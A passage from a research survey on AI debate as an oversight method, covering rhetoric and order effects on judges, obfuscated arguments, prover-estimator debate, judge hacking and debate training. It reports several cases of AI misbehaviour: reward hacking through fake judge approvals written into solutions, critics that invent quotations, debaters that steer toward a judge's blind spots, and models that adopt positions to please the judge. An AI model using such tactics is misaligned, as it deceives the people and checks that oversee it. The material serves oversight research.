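Relying on physical evidence didn't protect judges from rhetoric. In altered debates, judges who relied on it chose the altered side 69% of the time, slightly more than the 62% among all judges who explained their verdict. People can give a sensible reason for a verdict that rhetoric helped to produce, so reading transcripts, as Michael and colleagues did, may miss the influence of rhetoric.

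### Speaking order

Judges may also favour a side because of when it speaks. In the plain detective debates, 71% of judges chose the first speaker. Across all the debates, judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

Liu and colleagues describe this as a substantial order effect, but they never reversed the order within a story. The debater accusing the culprit always spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories and always second in the other two. If one pair of stories made for harder debates, the result would look the same.

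Votes by the website's readers give a rough measure of each story's difficulty. Readers clearly favoured the culprit over the innocent suspect in the quarterback and trophy stories, and less clearly in the necklace and briefcase stories. Within each pair, judges who explained their verdicts did better when the culprit's accuser spoke first. They scored 72% on the quarterback story against 51% on the trophy story, and 66% on the necklace story against 29% on the briefcase story. This makes a real advantage for the first speaker more plausible, but the readers had the full story, and a story that is easy to solve in full may still be hard to judge from a debate.

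Some other experiments have found the opposite. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four language models debated moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion before an AI judge. The debaters either wrote each round at the same time or took turns, which let the second speaker reply to what the first had just written and have the last word. When they took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings of models.

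A flaw in the design may account for part of this advantage. The first speaker chose which position to defend after reading a description of a judge whose views conflicted with its own. The models often switched to the position that such a judge would favour, which left their original position to the second speaker. But the AI judge that decided the debate was not given that description to act out, and was told to be objective. If it shared the models' usual opinions, the second speaker often had the easier side.

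People can also favour whatever comes last. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, gave mock jurors twelve pieces of information about an employee accused of stealing from a company safe. In the second of two experiments, with 332 participants, the share who voted to convict was roughly 25 percentage points higher when the incriminating evidence came last than when it came first. The earlier courtroom research they review found advantages for both early and late evidence.

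Memory might explain why these jurors and the judges of the detective debates reacted differently. The jurors saw each piece of evidence only once, whereas the judges could reread every speech. The second speaker in the detective debates also had less to gain from speaking last, because its rebuttal didn't respond to what the first speaker had written.

AI judges and people may also differ. When the six AI judges read the four plain detective debates, they chose the first speaker in 9 of 24 verdicts, while people reading the same texts chose the first speaker 71% of the time. Twenty-four verdicts are too few to establish that the AI judges preferred the second speaker, but they suggest that the first speaker's case was not obviously stronger.

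The direction of the order effect can also change when the debaters themselves decide the outcome. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) studied groups of three AI agents, one stronger than the other two, that discussed a multiple-choice question in turn for four rounds and then voted. In cases where the strong and weak models started with different answers and the group adopted one of them, the strong model's answer won 79.8% of the time when it spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. The first speaker in this format influences what the others go on to argue, unlike in a debate where a separate judge only reads the result.

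Speaking order is easier to deal with than rhetoric because the organiser controls it. If debaters write simultaneously, half the judges can read one side first and half the other. Order will still distort individual verdicts, but neither side will benefit on average, and a debater in training can't learn to exploit it. Debaters choose their own rhetoric, so if judges reward it, training will reinforce it.

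### Arguing for what a model believes

Researchers who run debate experiments usually call the side with the wrong answer dishonest, but a debater may not know that its answer is wrong. In a 2025 study, Carro and colleagues wanted to know whether models argue more persuasively for positions they actually hold, so they first measured the models' opinions. They asked each of the four models about 300 scenarios, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked each question five times and took the most common answer as the model's belief. They then reworded the scenarios and kept only the 145 on which no model changed its answer.

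This is a test of consistency, which is weaker than a test of belief. A model could give the same answer every time because it learned a standard response in training. The researchers call their method relatively weak.

All four models won more often when they argued for their own position, both in debate and in consultancy. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the models may have won more often with their own positions because the AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, already favoured those positions. Whichever model was arguing, the judge tended to pick the same position each time a scenario came up, in about 78% of consultancies and 85% of debates on average.

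A second AI judge, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments with each model's identity and beliefs hidden. It rated the arguments that models made against their own beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The researchers suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it sometimes does in people. The first judge's verdicts may also have depended more on the position than on how well the models defended it.

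No people judged these debates, and the questions had no correct answers, so the study can't show whether a model's belief in its case helps a human judge find the truth. It is more troubling for debate that the models often abandoned their own opinion when told that the judge would disagree, though they rarely did so without a description of the judge. If debaters can choose their answers, as in the original 2018 proposal, some may choose answers they expect the judge to like.

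## What happens when an argument is too long or too hard to check?

A false argument can win without any rhetoric if it is so long that nobody finds the mistake. In a debate, the opponent is supposed to find the mistake so that the judge needs to check only one step. In the prime-counting example, Bob can count the primes himself, so he can always say which half of Alice's count is wrong. But in experiments with human debaters, the honest side sometimes knew that a conclusion was false but couldn't say where the argument for it went wrong.

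### Debates about physics problems

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes tests in which people debated physics problems before a human judge. Michael and colleagues date these tests to 2020 and call them small-scale. They say the problems came mostly from *Thinking Physics*, a book of simple but counterintuitive questions. The first judges, hired online, often paid too little attention or reasoned badly. Barnes and Christiano then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges could think carefully but were unlikely to solve the debated problems without help.

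Dishonest debaters found several ways to avoid losing, and the researchers changed the rules in response.

| What the dishonest debater did | New rule |
|---|---|
| Gave vague answers and steered away from weak points | Both sides state explicit claims, and the debate continues on one disputed claim |
| Made true statements that were misleading when put together | The opponent can dispute whether the statements support the answer |
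| Made an ambiguous statement and chose its meaning later | Cross-examination |
| Kept returning to the same question | Debaters give up a little of their score to choose where the debate goes next |

Cross-examination relies on saving a copy of an AI debater at the moment it makes a statement. Suppose a debater says that a ball on a string "keeps its energy", which could refer to its energy of motion or its total energy. Later, the opponent can ask the saved copy which it meant. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't choose whichever meaning has become more convenient. If its answer conflicts with what the debater now claims, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. A debater can avoid this only by settling the details in advance, which gives the opponent a definite claim to challenge. Human debaters can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part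 of the debate answered for them.

### A flaw that neither side can find

An obfuscated argument has a flaw that neither the judge nor the opponent can locate in the time available. Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater can construct one. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue that this claim is true and implies their answer, then defend the claim in the same way. Eventually they are either defending something true or have made enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

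Formal logic gives an exact version. To defend a false claim F, the debater chooses a statement A that neither side can settle, and asserts two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

A dishonest debater can argue for a false claim F with two statements, "A" and "if A, then F", where A is an unsettled claim. Exactly one of these statements is false. If A is true, the second is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. If A is false, the first is false and the second is true, because logic treats any conditional with a false premise as true. The honest debater knows that F is false but would have to settle A to say which statement is wrong. The dishonest debater can split each statement in two again with a new unsettled claim. After seven rounds of splitting there are 128 statements, and still only one is false.

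Suppose an argument has 100 plausible steps, one of which is false, and the judge has time to check five at random. The chance of finding the flaw is 5/100, or 5%. A judge who began by thinking the argument equally likely to be sound or flawed in this way should barely change their mind when all five steps turn out to be correct:

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{five correct steps}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.51$$

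Random checks work much better when an argument can fail only through many errors.

| False steps among the 100 | Chance that five random checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 20 | 68% |
| 50 | 97% |

The honest debater can tell the judge that each step has a 1% chance of being the false one. But a dishonest debater can make the same objection to a correct argument, so the judge has to distinguish a step that is 99% likely to be true from one that is certain. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out for comparison, the widest disagreement about any final step was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, a requirement Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable.

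Cross-examination doesn't help, because the dishonest debater can't locate the flaw in its own argument. Each step has a clear meaning, and a saved copy of the debater would explain it consistently, but the copy can't locate the flaw either.

The honest debater could instead argue that this kind of argument tends to conceal errors. An experienced physicist may sense that an approach is needlessly messy, but that sense comes from solving many problems and is hard to justify to a layperson in a debate. This reply also helps only if correct arguments look different, and they can be just as long. The two honest arguments had about 20 to 30 steps each, even with most of their branches unfinished.

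Barnes and Christiano believe they could construct such arguments for every physics problem they were studying. They do not report how often judges accepted these arguments, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. It was also less clear that the arguments helped the dishonest side in free-form debates, because that side already had simpler ways to confuse matters.

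Arguments that are too long or too hard to check undermine the hope, based on the theory of debate, that judges can reach correct answers to questions they couldn't settle alone. The PSPACE proof by Irving and colleagues, and a later proof that uses cross-examination to cover the larger complexity class NEXP, both assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always find any flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with realistic debaters, judges can essentially trust only conclusions whose supporting argument is short enough for the debaters to write out and check in full.

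### Prover-estimator debate

One way to avoid obfuscation is to make debaters write out the whole argument in a form people could check. For a large program, this could mean documenting why every piece of code works. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) looks for a method that still follows only one branch of the argument. Its main change is that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw.

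The prover, Alice, answers a yes-or-no question and breaks her argument into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, says how likely each claim is to be true. In simplified form, the debate runs as follows:

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob estimates the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and divides the question into subclaims.
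3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The rules compare Bob's first estimate with what his new probabilities imply. Alice gains points, and Bob loses them, if she correctly predicted the direction of any difference. If she predicted the wrong direction, she loses points.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats with Bob's probability for it.
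6. When the claim is simple enough, a person decides whether it is true, and the rules compare that verdict with Bob's last estimate.

Suppose Bob says there is a 60% chance that a program works. Alice calls this too low and names two functions that must both be correct. If Bob gives each a 90% chance and treats them as independent, he implies an 81% chance that the program works. Alice gains 0.21 points on average, multiplied by a weight that grows with each round.

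Suppose the 100-step argument is arranged as ten groups of ten, with one false step that neither side can find. Bob says that the conclusion is almost certainly false and that each group has a 10% chance of containing the error. These estimates are consistent because exactly one group contains the error, so Alice gains nothing. She picks a group, and Bob gives each of its steps a 1% chance of being false. She then picks a step for the judge to check. In 99 cases out of 100 the step is true and she gains 0.01, but in the remaining case she loses 0.99. Her average gain is therefore zero, even though Bob doesn't know where the error is.

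Unfortunately, Bob can use the same tactic against a correct argument. Every step is then true, so Alice gains 0.01 each time. Honesty still pays better, but only slightly. The difference becomes larger if the argument doesn't depend on every step, which is the purpose of the paper's stability assumption. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong,

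$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

A conclusion that depends on all ten of its subclaims has $\rho = 10$, so a 1% doubt about each could mean a 10% doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a review in which two thirds of the studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives $\rho = 4$. To deny that most studies support the drug, Bob has to doubt the favourable ones by at least 25% on average. If those studies are sound, Alice can exploit this large error.

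The main theorem has two parts. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she can secure a minimum average reward whatever Bob does:

$$\text{average reward} \ge \frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of times the argument is divided. The second part limits what a dishonest Alice can earn. Whatever strategy she uses, there is a Bob, with computing needs not too much greater than hers, who can hold her to

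$$\text{average reward} \le \frac{P(\text{her answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

The margin $\eta$ shrinks as Bob uses more computation. If training reaches the equilibrium the paper describes, and nearly all the questions have stable arguments that Alice can answer, she almost always gives the correct answer.

With two levels of division, the guaranteed reward is $1/64$ when $\rho = 4$ but $1/1{,}000$ when $\rho = 10$. Bob's computation grows with $1/\eta^2$, so keeping the margin $\eta$ equally small relative to the reward takes about 240 times as much computation when $\rho = 10$. His computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so each round can have only a few.

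Stability affects whether the method is useful, but the method protects against false arguments even without it. If every argument for a true conclusion depends on many delicate steps, Alice may lose despite being right. Mathematical proofs are often like this, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. The method is better suited to evidence from many separate studies or witnesses.

An earlier preprint had an error in the main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability. Three co-authors found and corrected the error, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026. The result is mathematical, so experiments would still have to test whether real models trained this way give honest estimates.

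### How few questions a judge needs to answer

Human time is expensive, so a protocol is more practical if it needs very few human judgements. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the models predict most human judgements from what they have already learned, and people supply only those that the judging procedure requests. The paper therefore measures the human effort needed for training by the number of these requests.

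In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (binary digits) that a judge must read from the question and the debate to reach the right verdict. They ask how small this number can be. The debate itself can be much longer than the part the judge reads.

Their main method is also called cross-examination, although it involves no saved copies. Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation, where each step combines two earlier values. Bob either accepts the calculation or names a step that is wrong. The judge reads the number of that step, then its claimed result and the two values it uses. For a calculation of $m$ steps, the number of bits is at most

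$$\log_2 m + 3$$

An argument of about a million steps requires only 23 bits, 20 to identify the step and three to check it. The 100-step argument would need about ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem debate can solve efficiently, the number of queries needed grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the question's length. They also show that no method can do fundamentally better when every part of the input matters.

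The theorem assumes all-powerful debaters, so Bob always knows which step is wrong, but in an obfuscated argument he doesn't. The judge could still check any step by reading a few bits, but nobody would know which step to check. The theorem also measures only how much the judge reads, not how hard it is to assess. Checking one line of arithmetic may take a second, but deciding whether a legal principle applies to a contract could take a specialist all day.

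### Judges who make predictable mistakes

These theories treat human judgement as an oracle, a device that returns an answer to any question put to it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) still represents each question as $u$ and the human verdict as $\mathcal{O}(u)$, which is either 0 or 1. The verdict depends only on the question, so under this model a judge can't be swayed by hearing the same question in more impressive vocabulary.

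Random mistakes are fairly easy to handle. If a judge errs independently 10% of the time, asking three times and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to 2.8%. But a judge with a mistaken belief about physics will give the same wrong answer each time. According to *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, a protocol has to reach its conclusion through different questions to avoid such errors.

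A judge who rarely errs on ordinary questions may still err often in debates. Suppose a judge is wrong about 100 of 10,000 possible questions. If the final question of each debate were chosen at random, the judge would be wrong in 1% of debates. But a dishonest debater who knows which 100 they are can try to end the debate on one of them. If this works half the time, the error rate rises to at least 50%, although the judge is as competent as before. The opponent may have no flawed step to attack, because the judge mistakenly accepts the final claim as true.

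Judge hacking means winning a debate by exploiting the judge's predictable errors. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata showed in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) how systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and called urgently for solutions. In a talk on the same problem, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris explains that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots. Juries are a partial remedy if their members don't share the same biases.

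The theory describes a weakness but doesn't estimate how common it is. To exploit it, a debater must predict the judge's mistakes and steer the debate plausibly toward one of them, while the opponent tries to steer it elsewhere. The detective experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that the first condition can be met, since rhetoric moved verdicts in a fairly predictable direction. It doesn't test the second, because its opponents couldn't react.

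The institute's post proposes a partial defence that doesn't require knowing where the judge errs. Bob may overrule the judge on a small share of questions, say 1%, and Alice wins only if her argument survives. An argument that depends on one unusual judgement would fail, while one with several independent lines of support could succeed. A saved copy of Bob would decide which judgements to reject, to keep him from changing his mind to suit each debate, and random tests would check that the copy doesn't reject too many.

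It is hard to decide which questions the 1% should refer to. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they usually meet, but about most of those that trained debaters would choose. Once the debaters are trained, researchers can observe which questions they choose, but still need to know how often judges get those questions wrong. They could have teams of experts spend much longer on a sample, though this helps only where more effort produces better answers. A commenter on the post also objected that Bob could overrule every judgement relevant to a narrow topic and still stay below 1% of all questions, so Alice would lose even if she were right.

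### Evaluators who expect the AI to be right

People who know that an AI is usually right may look for reasons to agree with it, a predictable mistake that they can make even when the AI is not a skilled debater. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two studies using difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers. Unlike the consultants in most debate experiments, the AI defended the answer it favoured, a setup the researchers call open consultancy. That answer was correct 75% of the time, and the researchers told participants that the AI was usually but not always right.

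In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions before and after talking to a GPT-3.5 model. They spent about seven minutes on each question. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Everyone received advice on questioning the model, such as restarting the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All participants, before talking to the AI | 55% |
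| After, without the two arguments | 69% |
| After, with the two arguments | 73% |
| The AI alone | 75% |

Participants did better with the AI's help, but taken together they did worse than if they had accepted every answer it favoured. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, but the arguments improved accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong ($p < 0.001$). This result was exploratory, with only about 96 such judgements in each group.

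Reading the arguments seems to have made participants defer less to the AI. Without the arguments, talking to the AI shifted participants towards its answer by the equivalent of going from 50% to 83% confidence, compared with 50% to 74% with them. Deferring less improves accuracy when the AI is wrong but could reduce it when the AI is right, and the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. The researchers found no such loss in accuracy, although participants who had read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall.

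Across both groups, people answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI's original answer was wrong. In the other cases, about 62%, they sided with the error or stayed undecided. In 20 of the 72 successes, the AI switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants found contradictions in what it said, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or did both. A model that made the same mistake consistently would be harder to catch in this way.

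The second study gave people far more time to check answers than Wen and colleagues' RLHF experiment did. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. Participants gave a probability for each answer before seeing GPT-4's response, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research. Half the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

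| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, suggested questions and online research | 73% |
| Online research alone (10 people) | 73% |
| Accepting every GPT-4 answer | 75% |

After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This remained true later in the study, when they could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any of the claims behind an answer may have made people more confident in it. For instance, GPT-4 might describe a legal rule accurately but apply it to the wrong facts. A participant who looked up the rule and found that it exists might then trust the answer more without having checked whether the rule applies.

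The participants' research helped somewhat, because confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right. But the study can't establish that confirmation bias caused the increase. Online sources may also be misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, so people who had never seen its answer might have become more confident in the same mistake. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare changes in confidence between people who had and hadn't seen GPT-4's answer.

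The ten people who worked without AI had almost the same average accuracy as the 106 who saw GPT-4's answers, but their results varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer may pull weak and strong evaluators towards its own level of accuracy. This is only a possibility, because the group without AI was so small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random.

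The suggested questions didn't help, and they slightly lowered accuracy in the first wave of participants. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to guide a non-expert's research productively, so the result is better evidence about weak suggestions than about good ones.

### A more optimistic result, reanalysed

In a 2022 experiment, Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. People seemed able to get useful information from an unreliable system by questioning it carefully.

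Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a different pattern on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, where participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message and reply with the model. A replication showed the same pattern. This suggests a simpler strategy, in which participants answer when they know the answer and otherwise accept what the model says.

An invented example shows how this could produce the original result. Out of 100 questions with four options each, a person knows 30 answers and guesses the rest, for an expected score of about 48. The model gets 60% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person answers the 30 they know and copies the model on the other 70, the expected score is $30 + 42 = 72$. The pair outscores either one alone, even though the person hasn't detected a single error in the model's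 reasoning. If the model also knew those 30 answers, the pair would score no higher than the model alone.

The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy. Harder questions may have led them both to talk longer and to be wrong more often. It also doesn't explain why people and the model did better together on QuALITY, where the answers were in a story. But it shows why a team doing better than either member alone isn't enough evidence that people can judge a more knowledgeable AI.

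A stricter test would compare an oversight method with just reading the answer that a strong model favours. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges had beaten this baseline with a modern frontier model. The successful debate experiments compared debate with consultants who were wrong half the time, which is an easier baseline to beat.

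## Does training AI debaters to win make them truthful or only convincing?

The debate experiments with human judges didn't use the verdicts to train the models. In the 2018 proposal, each verdict also serves as a reward, so over thousands of debates the debaters learn to argue in whatever way wins.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI judge accepts 30% of ordinary wrong arguments but 90% of those that use a certain trick, and that a model uses the trick in 1% of its wrong arguments. In a single round of debates before training, the judge accepts about 31% of wrong arguments. After training at a strength of $\beta = 10$ in the RLHF formula, with acceptance as the reward, the model uses the trick in 80% of its wrong arguments, and the judge accepts 78% of wrong arguments. The opponent in a debate is supposed to stop such tricks from working, but it is also training to win and may find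 its own tricks.

The studies below use AI judges as stand-ins for people. They can show whether competition pushes debaters towards correct answers or towards exploiting a weaker AI judge whose habits stay fixed, but not how often people would fall for the same tricks. None of them tested trained debaters on human judges, whereas Wen and colleagues did test the results of RLHF on human evaluators.

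People and AI judges can also react differently to debate. Carro and colleagues found that debates made people more accurate. Debates on the same topics raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models were already much more accurate than people before the debates, so they had less to gain. The results for AI judges apply more directly to companies that already use such judges in training.

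### Debaters that choose their own side

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debaters that had not been trained to debate, using nine sets of questions. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the AI judges were weaker models. The AI judges did better when they watched a debate than when they heard from a single consultant arguing for a randomly assigned side.

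A tougher comparison is with an AI judge that answers alone. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate helped every judge except the weakest. When the judge and debaters had the same information, as in mathematics, debate gave GPT-3.5 a small advantage ($p = 0.037$) and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. The weakest judge and the one as strong as the debaters did better alone.

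The researchers also examined cases where a model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which was correct for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Without an opponent, AI judges tended to accept the model's choice whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued for the other answer, the judges rejected many more wrong choices but also more correct ones, so their average accuracy was often lower.

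For training, average accuracy is less important than how much more often correct answers earn a reward than wrong ones:

$$J = P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{correct}) - P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{wrong})$$

In an invented example, 88% of a model's answers are correct.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AI judge's accuracy | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 95% | 85% | 85% | 0.10 |
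| Opponent | 85% | 50% | 81% | 0.35 |

The AI judge is less accurate with an opponent, but it gives the model a much stronger incentive to be correct.

Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, stronger debaters improved accuracy only slightly. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments, a rough substitute for training, made no substantial difference.

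### Self-play on hidden stories

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate stories from QuALITY that the judge could not see. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had trained on human verdicts from the studies by Michael et al. and Khan et al. Before that training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time.

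Training worked as follows:

1. The model debates a copy of itself, with each side assigned an answer.
2. At each turn, the model writes two alternative speeches.
3. The debate continues from each speech, and the AI judge states its confidence in the model's side at the end.
4. Training makes the speech that led to higher confidence more likely.

One model was trained to win debates without being told which answers were correct. Its win rate against other versions of itself from the same training run rose from 31% to 67%, and the AI judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. A model trained as a consultant, which argues without an opponent, also became more convincing, but the AI judge's accuracy did not improve.

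The debaters ended up quoting nearly twice as many words from the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. To check whether the models had only learned what appealed to one AI judge, Arnesen and colleagues showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which was not used in training. The two AI judges agreed almost perfectly on which versions of the debater were more convincing (a correlation of 0.98), but much less on which versions of the consultant were (0.51).

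The AI judge's accuracy averaged 68% with one consultant and 77% with debate. It reached 75% when the judge read two consultants side by side, neither of whom could reply to the other. Most of the gain therefore came from hearing both sides, which fits the evidence from human judges, and probably not from debaters having learned to refute each other.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether training makes a model truthful. The model never chose an answer, so it could only get better at defending whichever one it received.

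### When a critic helps an AI judge

In newer experiments, a proposer model writes its own solution and a critic comments on it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this format on programming problems and grid puzzles, without any training. The critic was free to agree with the proposer. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

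The table shows the AI judge's results without and with a critic. The values in the last column are approximate and calculated from the published figures.

| Debaters / AI judge | Error rate | Share of errors that accept a wrong answer | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 19.2% → 8.3% | 96% → 100% | 49% → 22% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5, puzzles | 30.3% → 19.3% | 92% → 96% | 70% → 47% |
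| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B, code | 19.5% → 12.1% | 82% → 72% | 61% → 33% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B, code | 18.1% → 16.9% | 75% → 80% | 42% → 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 23.6% → 22.4% | 56% → 67% | 38% → 43% |

Most errors came from accepting a wrong answer, which in training would reward the proposer for being wrong. In the first three pairings, the critic reduced these errors by a third to slightly more than half. In the other two, it made no clear difference to accuracy.

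Elasky and colleagues argue that a critic helps only if it is better than the AI judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks the critic's claims. In one failure, the gpt-oss critic pointed out that a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero, and gave 99% confidence that the program was correct. In a sample of its correct verdicts, the same judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

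Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and another AI model decided what counted as checking. The advantage of debate also shrank with a larger AI judge, from 14 points with Qwen3.5-35B to about 3 with Qwen3.5-122B on the study's main measure, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong answers. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening comment, and further exchanges added nothing measurable.

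AI judges may also accept a critic's mistakes. In a later update to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, a measure of how reliably it identified cases, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably err more often on harder problems, which would explain some of the gap, but the researchers suspect that the judge was mostly accepting the critic's conclusions without checking them.

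A commenter objected that the setup was more like giving a grader an assistant than staging a debate, since the critic didn't have to disagree. The researchers agreed that the format wasn't adversarial. Their results are therefore evidence that a good second opinion is valuable, but the effect of competition has to be tested separately.

### Debate training in mathematics

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested that effect directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting errors in how it is given. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems and did not change during training.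 The model being trained solved slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge.

In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the AI judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of votes in favour. In debate, a critic added a short comment on the proposer's solution before the vote. If six of the eight votes favoured the proposer, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model learned both roles. For comparison, the researchers trained another model on the true answers, which neither the baseline nor debate used.

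| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| AI judge, with critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held steady |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the AI judge's verdicts alone and training on true answers:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

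The two-point gain is modest, and it matters more that performance held steady under debate training. A developer without true answers to compare against would see the baseline's reward rising and have no sign that its solutions were getting worse. The AI judge's verdicts also became less accurate as baseline training went on, but stayed about as reliable for much longer in debate.

The baseline model learned to write comments in its solutions as if it were the AI judge or a critic approving the answer. It did so in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. It also used authoritative language and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The AI judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer didn't use the same tricks late in training, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally blamed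 the problem.

These tricks spread easily because one trick can work on every problem, while a method for solving a geometry problem may not help with algebra. When the researchers trained models on only a fifth of the problems, the reward that models earned from the AI judge carried over to new problems better than the reward they earned from true answers.

Debate training was also slower, because the researchers used a learning rate a quarter as large to keep the two roles stable and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. The slower training may explain some of the delay in reward hacking, though it would not obviously explain the higher peak. The comparison is based on three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with true answers.

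### What the critic learned

Training made the proposer's answers more accurate, but it didn't make the critic honest. Under the standard instructions, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because its reward was higher when the AI judge rejected the solution. Some of its objections identified missing steps, but others were quibbles over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

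When the researchers weakened the AI judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, the critic behaved worse, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. Letting the proposer reply made the AI judge's verdicts more reliable and the solutions more accurate, even though the proposer replied with capital letters and accusations.

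The researchers had to keep critiques between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won on almost every problem, because the AI judge favoured longer text. Kenton and colleagues think debate training with current models will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. But the limit also stops a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Human judges might need a different limit, since people in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues usually disliked padding.

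In a separate test, the researchers gave the critic an incentive to be truthful by rewarding it for leading the AI judge to the correct verdict, whichever it was. Even then, the critic improved only slowly. Another version of the critic had learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, so it was evidently harder to convince this judge of the truth than to recognize it.

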